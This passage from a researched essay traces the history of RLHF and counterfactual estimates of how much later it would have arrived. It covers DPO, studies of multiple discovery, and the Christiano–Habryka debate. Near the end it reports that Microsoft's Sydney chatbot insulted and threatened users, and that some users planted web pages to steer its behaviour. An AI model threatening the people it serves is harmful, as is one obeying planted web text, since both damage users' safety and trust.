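Around the same time, CarperAI, a group that grew out of the open-source collective EleutherAI, was building trlX, a library for running RLHF on larger models. The group announced plans for an open equivalent of InstructGPT before ChatGPT came out. trlX was inspired by TRL, a library that Leandro von Werra had started in 2020 to reproduce the method of Ziegler and colleagues. These groups shared no staff with the 2017 team, but they built on OpenAI's work.

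Here is how the systems compare, with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, added at the end:

| Date | System | Human ratings in training | Reward model or classifier | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | FLAN (Google) | No | No | No |
| October 2021 | T0 (open collaboration) | No | No | No |
| January 2022 | LaMDA (Google) | Yes/no labels on replies | Classifiers for quality and safety | No |
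| May 2022 | Quark (academic) | None collected | Existing automatic scorers | A variant based on imitation |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Corrections; ratings only in experiments | Safety classifier | No |
| October 2022 | RL4LMs (academic) | Mostly automatic measures instead | Yes | Yes |
| October 2022 | trlX (open source) | Supplied by the user | Supplied by the user | Yes |
| December 2022 | OPT-IML (Meta) | No | No | No |
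| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Over 1.4 million comparisons | Two reward models | Yes |

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and other companies soon followed its approach. Baidu said it had used RLHF for Ernie Bot, which it launched in March 2023. On 18 July, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta described the method in detail in *Llama 2*, seven months after OPT-IML.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Labelers marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta set the training loss to require a wider gap in scores when the difference was large. Besides adopting the method, Meta used comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had made public to start training the reward models.

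The chat model went through five rounds of RLHF. In the first four, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. They added PPO only in the last round. Even the best-documented adoption of RLHF in 2023 therefore relied heavily on imitating a model's best outputs, as OpenAI had done for text-davinci-002.

### No need or no proof

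Google and Meta may have known about RLHF but seen no need to use it earlier, or they may have doubted that it would work well enough to justify the effort.

FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML fit the first explanation. Their developers wanted models that did well on established tests, and imitation was giving large improvements. A revised version of the FLAN paper correctly describes InstructGPT as a model of similar size trained with reinforcement learning to produce outputs that people prefer. Wei and colleagues list InstructGPT as related work and suggest adding more tasks to their own method.

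That explanation is less convincing for LaMDA and BlenderBot 3. Both teams wanted a chatbot that people would enjoy and that wouldn't offend them, knew that a larger pretrained model was not enough, and paid for human feedback. RLHF was meant to meet this need, but both teams chose other methods. Google's choice is easy to understand, because when it published LaMDA, OpenAI's most detailed RLHF results were still about summaries.

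Touvron and colleagues give the most direct evidence of doubt about reinforcement learning. They recalled that many of them had preferred supervised training at the start of the Llama 2 project, because each example seemed to teach the model more. Reinforcement learning was known for instability, and many language researchers found it rather obscure. They changed their minds after finding it highly effective for the time and money it took. They were looking back on a project that had gone well, but their account matches the doubts in the title of the RL4LMs paper.

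The timing alone can't show whether developers adopted RLHF because of the evidence for it or for commercial reasons. Within a week, ChatGPT showed that a chatbot trained with RLHF could please the public and gave competitors a commercial reason to build one. InstructGPT had provided strong evidence nine months earlier, but a large company might need that long to hire labelers and train a model. Some teams may have started in 2022 and published nothing.

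Google and Meta seem to have already seen the value of human judgments, but not of combining comparisons with reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had never developed RLHF, both companies would probably have continued to use classifiers, corrections and filtered examples until competition exposed the weaknesses of those methods.

### Three simpler methods

By spring 2023, many more people were working on the problem, and three groups published ways to avoid PPO within seven weeks:

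- **RRHF**, 11 April, by Zheng Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University. It trains the model to give higher-ranked answers a higher average probability per token, and to imitate the best one.
- **SLiC-HF**, 17 May, by Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google. It requires the preferred answer to be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, 29 May, by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University.

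DPO starts from Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(reward / β) and rescales them. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If someone gives you the policy and the starting model, you can work out what the reward must have been:

reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + constant

The constant comes from the rescaling. It is very hard to calculate, because it involves every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels out. Let R be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Then

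P(A preferred to B) = R(A)^β / (R(A)^β + R(B)^β)

and the loss is −log of this probability, just as for a reward model. Suppose a labeler preferred A, and training has so far doubled A's probability and halved B's. R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 0.5. With β = 1, the formula gives A a 0.8 chance of winning and the loss is 0.22. With β = 0.1, the chance is only 0.53 and the loss is 0.63, so training will keep pushing the two answers apart.

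DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, as they would in supervised fine-tuning. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO look more like a multiple discovery than anything else after 2017. DPO appeared twelve days after SLiC-HF, too soon to have been a response to it. SLiC-HF extended a method that Zhao and colleagues had posted in 2022, so its central idea did not come from RRHF. RRHF's ranking loss came from another 2022 paper on summarization. All three methods do the same job with different formulas, so they count as the same discovery under the functional standard but not the strict one.

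None of the three groups worked independently of RLHF, though. Each presented its method as a replacement for PPO and tested it on comparisons that OpenAI or Anthropic had released. The timing of their work is better evidence of growing attention to the problem than of independent discovery. Kaufmann and colleagues found that for a long time hardly anyone had trained policies directly on comparisons, yet three groups did so within six months of ChatGPT's release. This fits Merton's view of discovery, since the number of investigators had just risen sharply.

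Companies soon used DPO in their own models. The French company Mistral used it for the instruction-following version of Mixtral (Chalkidis, 2025, *Decoding Alignment*). In 2024, a year after adopting RLHF, Meta replaced the reinforcement learning step with DPO for Llama 3, after finding that DPO needed less computation than PPO and worked better.

Panchenko's *RLHF without RL* describes a debate about whether RLHF was ever really reinforcement learning. In a single pass, the policy learns from its own outputs and a reward model, so all the information from people enters when the reward model learns from comparisons. This is less true when developers keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, as Anthropic did each week.

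### Preferences beside checkable answers

Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has again become central to language model training, this time for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model receives a reward for a correct answer, so nobody has to compare responses. *Tülu 3* called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

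Lambert writes that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. DeepSeek divided R1's training in much this way, first rewarding correct answers and then, in the final stage, adding reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models also lists both a reward model trained on human preferences and rewards that a fixed rule can calculate. Some specialised models are exceptions. For Magistral, Mistral's reasoning model, Chalkidis reports only training on problems with checkable solutions.

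Preference training is still a standard step. Chalkidis reviewed the published documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and called RLHF, or a similar technique, the cornerstone of alignment after pretraining. But people supply a shrinking share of the judgments, because developers increasingly use other models to write or grade the answers. Nobody outside the companies can say how far this has gone, because recent documents disclose little about human feedback and, according to Lambert, very few open models are released with the human preference data used to train them.

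Companies could also have come to RLHF through checkable rewards. In July 2022, Hung Le and colleagues at Salesforce published *CodeRL*, which used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model on programming problems, with rewards that depended on whether its programs passed a set of tests. A company with a system like that and classifiers like LaMDA's would have had the main parts of RLHF, and would only have had to replace the tests with the classifiers.

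## Estimates of how much later it would have come

Nobody can test what would have happened after 2017 if Christiano and his colleagues had been in other jobs, so every estimate of the delay is a guess, though some are better supported than others. Studies of how often scientists duplicate one another's work give an idea of what delay is normal. Several people who worked on RLHF, or argued about it afterwards, have also estimated the delay.

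### Lists of multiple discoveries

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have independently invented the electric railroad, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether railroads and electric motors had made it inevitable. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who makes it, although nobody can tell this in advance.

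According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only a few hours before Elisha Gray. If the race to develop RLHF was as close, RLHF would have arrived at almost the same time without the 2017 paper.

The usual objection to lists of multiple inventors is that they count different things as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas give five claimants to the steamboat, but that label covers both a boat that once crept up a river and one that carries paying passengers. A broader label takes in more inventors. A list compiled today under "learning from human feedback, 2016–2019" could include the Atari agents, the translation systems, Facebook's question-answering bot and the summarizers from Darmstadt, while one under "a recipe for making a language model follow customers' instructions" would include only OpenAI.

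Lists of successes also leave out the people who tried and failed. Merton accepted this, and wrote that inevitability holds only under conditions that nobody has identified very well. Historians rarely know how many scientists were working on a problem, or how good they were, so they can't say how many could have dropped out before the discovery became unlikely. Merton also thought that other people would eventually rediscover everything a great scientist found, but that it would take several lesser scientists to do it. Without the 2017 team, several groups might therefore have each supplied a part of the work, which would probably have taken longer.

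Luck can also produce multiples without anything being inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or hindering it. Suppose that each possible discovery has, on average, one independent discoverer, and that luck decides which discoveries get more. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, then gives these shares:

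- no discoverer: 37%
- one discoverer: 37%
- two discoverers: 18%
- three or more: 8%

A historian in this world could compile a long list of multiples even though scientists had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries. In 1986, Simonton ran six computer simulations with different assumptions, such as whether scientists hear about one another's successes and failures. The simulations produced similar patterns of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. This seriously limits their use here, because the chance that nobody else would have developed RLHF is what is in doubt.

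### How often researchers get scooped

A better method is to start with all the work in a field and count how much of it somebody else duplicates. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom (1974) | Scientists' current projects, in a 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein (2020) | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
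| Painter and colleagues (2020) | Important new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) | US patent applications, from disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |

Hagstrom's respondents said someone had already beaten them to 1.2% of their current projects. Clancy doubled this figure, assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects. He thinks the figure from Painter and colleagues is too high, since one author may have introduced the same term in two papers.

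Hill and Stein have the best data. Biologists who work out a protein's structure normally deposit it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The records therefore include teams that finished the same work without knowing about each other. This largely avoids the problem of forestalled discoveries, because the second team had done the work before it could read the first team's paper.

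Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that both report the same discovery. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The pairs are useful for studying what happens after a double discovery, but they don't show how common double discoveries are, because his method only works for papers that enough people have cited.

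Clancy then asks how long a discovery would have to wait if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that it will still be unpublished after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, though. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins received nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy illustrates important work with a 10% chance each year, which reduces the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years to 12%.

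Able people can miss useful results for a long time. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, even though he had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. When communication with the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had worked extensively on such problems. Clancy cites this as an example of how far two isolated communities can diverge, though he adds that it isn't clear the separation did much harm to the quality of American mathematics.

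Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought RLHF was impractical. A few years later, any company with a large language model had a commercial reason to make it do what users asked, so the chance that someone else would have developed RLHF must have been much higher than before 2017.

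### A simple model of the delay

If other people would take a step at a rate of h per year, the chance that at least one of them has taken it within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−ht)

With h = 0.5 and t = 2, ht is 1 and the chance is 1 − 0.37, or 63%. After five years it is 92%. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Other values give very different answers:

| Rate h | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years | Time until the odds are even |
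|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (about the usual scooping rate) | 5% | 12% | 28 years |
| 0.1 (about Clancy's rate for important ideas) | 18% | 39% | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 63% | 92% | 17 months |
| 1 | 86% | 99% | 8 months |

So a rate of 0.5 a year is optimistic by the standards of science in general. The argument for it is that many different methods could have worked. Between June 2017 and January 2022, three groups trained text systems with the help of learned predictions of human judgments, and probably would have done so without the 2017 paper: the translation researchers around Kreutzer, the Darmstadt summarization group, and Google with LaMDA. Three in 4.6 years is about 0.65 a year.

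But this count has the same fault as Ogburn and Thomas's list. One of the systems could only translate, another chose sentences from news articles, and LaMDA did not use reinforcement learning. If the step is defined as RLHF on a general language model, there are no independent cases.

The rate h would also have risen over time, because better language models made the method work better and gave more people a reason to look for it. When the rate changes, the sum of the yearly rates replaces ht. Suppose OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-2 in September 2019, and that the rate for everyone else was 0.1 in the first year, 0.3 in each of the next two years, when GPT-3 was available, and 1 after that. The chance that someone had fine-tuned a language model with RLHF would then be 10% after one year, 50% after three and 82% after four. The three-year mark is September 2022, two months before ChatGPT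 came out.

The jump to 1 is the weakest of these assumptions. Many people started working on this problem in 2023 because they had seen ChatGPT. Without RLHF, ChatGPT might not have existed or might have been less impressive, and the rate would have risen later.

The model also covers only the first step. OpenAI took two and a half years to get from its 2019 experiments to the InstructGPT paper. A company that made the first step in September 2022 and went at the same pace would have finished in early 2025. It would still have had to do the work, though better models and more money would probably have made it faster.

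### Christiano's estimate

People who argue about the effect of RLHF often mean different delays. One is the delay to RLHF itself. Another is the delay to a chatbot that the public wants to use, which could be short even if RLHF came years late, as long as something else worked nearly as well. Many of them care most about the delay to powerful AI, meaning systems that could transform society, because they worry that it is coming too soon.

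Christiano's 2023 defence of his work covers all of them. He wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team did it before it mattered much commercially, and he thought other people would have done it once it did. In terms of the model, he thinks h was low at first and rose steeply. He thought RLHF would fail to catch on only if cruder methods worked just as well.

He expected a much smaller effect on chatbots. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to OpenAI's decision to train it as a conversational assistant and make it easy for anyone to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He wrote that the public would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That argument is reasonable for a world in which OpenAI held ChatGPT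 back, but weaker for a world without RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF for GPT-4 too.

His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The number of days follows from the guessed percentage, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days, so it adds no evidence. He placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

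Christiano was defending his own work, so he had a strong reason to prefer a low estimate, but he made some concessions. He thought the best argument against the value of his work was that most research meant to go beyond RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3, so his team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else meanwhile. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with medium-sized versions of GPT-3, and judged that he had been wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. He also thought that any harm safety researchers had done came more from helping to train language models than from developing RLHF.

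Amodei has claimed that OpenAI scaled up its models partly to use RLHF on them. To the extent that he is right, everyone else would have had to wait longer for a model to apply the method to if OpenAI had not been pursuing RLHF.

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up dangerous technology. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make something happen sooner or differently. His position is consistent as long as the timing mattered more for safety research than for business. A method that arrives three years before companies need it gives safety researchers three more years to study it but doesn't bring products out any sooner.

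### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing the risks of AI, thought this greatly understated the effect. He saw RLHF as the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and ChatGPT as the cause of a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Habryka also had a stake, since he had been arguing for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right.

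Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable. If every important event in AI had an effect that large, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than investment really varies. He came round when he learned how broadly Habryka defined investment. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion a year, including much of what Google and Microsoft spend on their own work, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. (A commenter thought the major companies would spend more like $50 billion in 2023, which would make the share much larger.)

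Christiano also pointed out a flaw in his own objection, which is that the combined variation from independent causes grows only with the square root of their number. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, it would take 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each to produce that variation, because √(100 × 10²) = 100. So there could be many effects of the size Habryka proposed.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of the money ChatGPT attracted. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money would go more directly into developing powerful AI than most investment does, perhaps making it three to five times as effective. He also gave some weight to the possibility that the race between the big companies would matter enormously.

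These weeks are estimates of ChatGPT's whole effect, and RLHF accounts for only some of them. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised learning would have done almost as well, which would make RLHF's share very small. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that someone else would have developed RLHF a little later, so both are too high as estimates of the 2017 paper's effect.

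### Checking Habryka's claims

Habryka supported his case with several factual claims, and some of them don't hold up.

He was wrong to write that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, as Christiano replied, and had trained it on people's demonstrations. In the InstructGPT experiments, training on demonstrations alone produced much of the improvement over GPT-3.

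He also gave the time between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, from the middle of 2020 to the end of November 2022. The correction helps his argument, because other companies had a year longer to do what OpenAI did. The chance that no unconnected company would do it in two and a half years would have been 78% if h had been 0.1 throughout, 29% if it had been 0.5, and 8% if it had been 1. The lack of a rival is therefore evidence for a low rate, at least before ChatGPT, especially since OpenAI had published the method and other companies did not have to discover it.

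Habryka's most important claim was that no other lab focused on AI capabilities had its own RLHF pipeline, except Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its people came from OpenAI. DeepMind is a clear counterexample, since it published GopherCite and Sparrow before ChatGPT came out. Later in the exchange, he asked only for examples of RLHF teams that didn't descend from Christiano's work. DeepMind doesn't qualify, and neither do Google and Meta, which had not used reinforcement learning for their chatbots. His original claim was false, but the weaker version is true and supports most of the same argument.

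The two men also disagreed about whether Schulman would have developed RLHF anyway or stayed away from it out of concern for safety. Christiano, who believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, thought Schulman wanted to make useful things and doubted that safety concerns would have kept him away. Neither man quoted Schulman, so each gave only his own impression of a colleague. Schulman's background in reinforcement learning makes Christiano's view more plausible, but Schulman worked at the same company, so he is a poor example of what an outsider would have done.

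Habryka's last piece of evidence was Sydney, an early version of the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took it as an example of what companies would have had without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. However, the belief that Sydney lacked RLHF was based on another commenter's guess, and Habryka made his conclusion conditional on that guess being right. Sydney would be excellent evidence if Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF.

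Even if the guess was right, Microsoft may simply have done the job badly. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, although neither had been trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to change its behaviour by planting pages there. Habryka makes a good broader point that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when people try to provoke it. A company might have had a likeable chatbot without RLHF and still been afraid to release it.

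Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano used to argue that RLHF couldn't be holding back commercial AI, because companies would already be working on it if it were. If Christiano did argue this, the years after GPT-3 are evidence against his argument and further support for Habryka's position. Companies can overlook a useful method for some time, even after it has been published, and the more often they do so, the lower h should be.

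### A chatbot without RLHF

Another forum commenter went further than Christiano and argued that a company with a powerful pretrained model could turn it into a chatbot without RLHF. The commenter wrote that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions without reinforcement learning is a "very obvious" idea for anyone who wants to sell one, and that several groups were working on it at the same time as OpenAI. PPO gave better results, but not dramatically better. ChatGPT's interface set off the race, since models that followed instructions were already available to programmers and had not become as popular.

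The claim about timing is correct, since FLAN and T0 both came out before the InstructGPT paper. But both relied mainly on academic tasks, and OpenAI's labelers clearly preferred a model trained on demonstrations of what customers wanted. The method was obvious, but it was less obvious which examples to train on. A company might have needed to release a mediocre chatbot first to find out what people wanted from one.

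The commenter doesn't seem to have been trying to protect the reputation of RLHF research. They wrote in the same comment that most of it, after the first few papers, has little value for safety, and that a new paper making RLHF twice as efficient would basically just improve AI's capabilities.

The argument about the interface is harder to judge. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release, which UBS analysts called the fastest growth of any consumer internet application they could recall. After this growth, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. But the number of users doesn't show why they came. One person who had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests found ChatGPT much better at conversation. Another thought the interfaces were about equally convenient and that ChatGPT's longer memory made the difference. ChatGPT was also free.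 OpenAI changed all these things at once, so the release doesn't show how a supervised chatbot with the same interface would have done.

### A world without early concern about safety

In a fictional scenario published in 2025, David Manheim imagined a world without an early AI safety movement, and therefore without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Some people blame that movement for starting the race to build powerful AI, and Manheim wanted to show that the alternative might have been no better. He said that the scenario is not evidence.

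In his scenario, researchers at Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs still invent the transformer because they need it for translation, but nobody is in a hurry to make it bigger. Reinforcement learning is a tool for traffic routing and advertising auctions, and its researchers are still working on Atari games. The first large language models appear quietly as services for businesses. Training them on human preferences is expensive and companies see little reason to do it, so they block bad outputs with lists of forbidden words. Language models spread through offices in 2025, without the years of hype.

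In Manheim's account, preference training still arrives, but years late and with a commercial origin. Academics find that it reduces customer complaints but makes the systems' operators complacent. Vendors sell it as "variance control" because the word "safety" means nothing to their customers.

Powerful AI is not much delayed, however. Once companies notice that larger models work better, they can build them with the chips and money of the late 2020s. By early 2027 they are building models beyond anything available in 2025, and hardly anyone has thought about the risks. Christiano had similarly argued that if useful AI arrived later, people would underestimate it for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He thought this would cancel most of the time gained by avoiding RLHF.

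Manheim's scenario removes far more than the 2017 paper, so its dates can't be used to estimate how much later RLHF would have come. It also depends on companies not noticing for years that scale pays off. Manheim complained that his critics treated technology as predetermined, and asked whether Microsoft or Facebook would really have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. He pointed to solar power, which he said had been neglected for decades although the technology was available. That example shows that technology can be delayed for decades when nobody sees a market. But by late 2020, GPT-3 had shown companies a market for language models. It would still have done so without the 2017 paper, unless OpenAI needed RLHF as a reason to build it.
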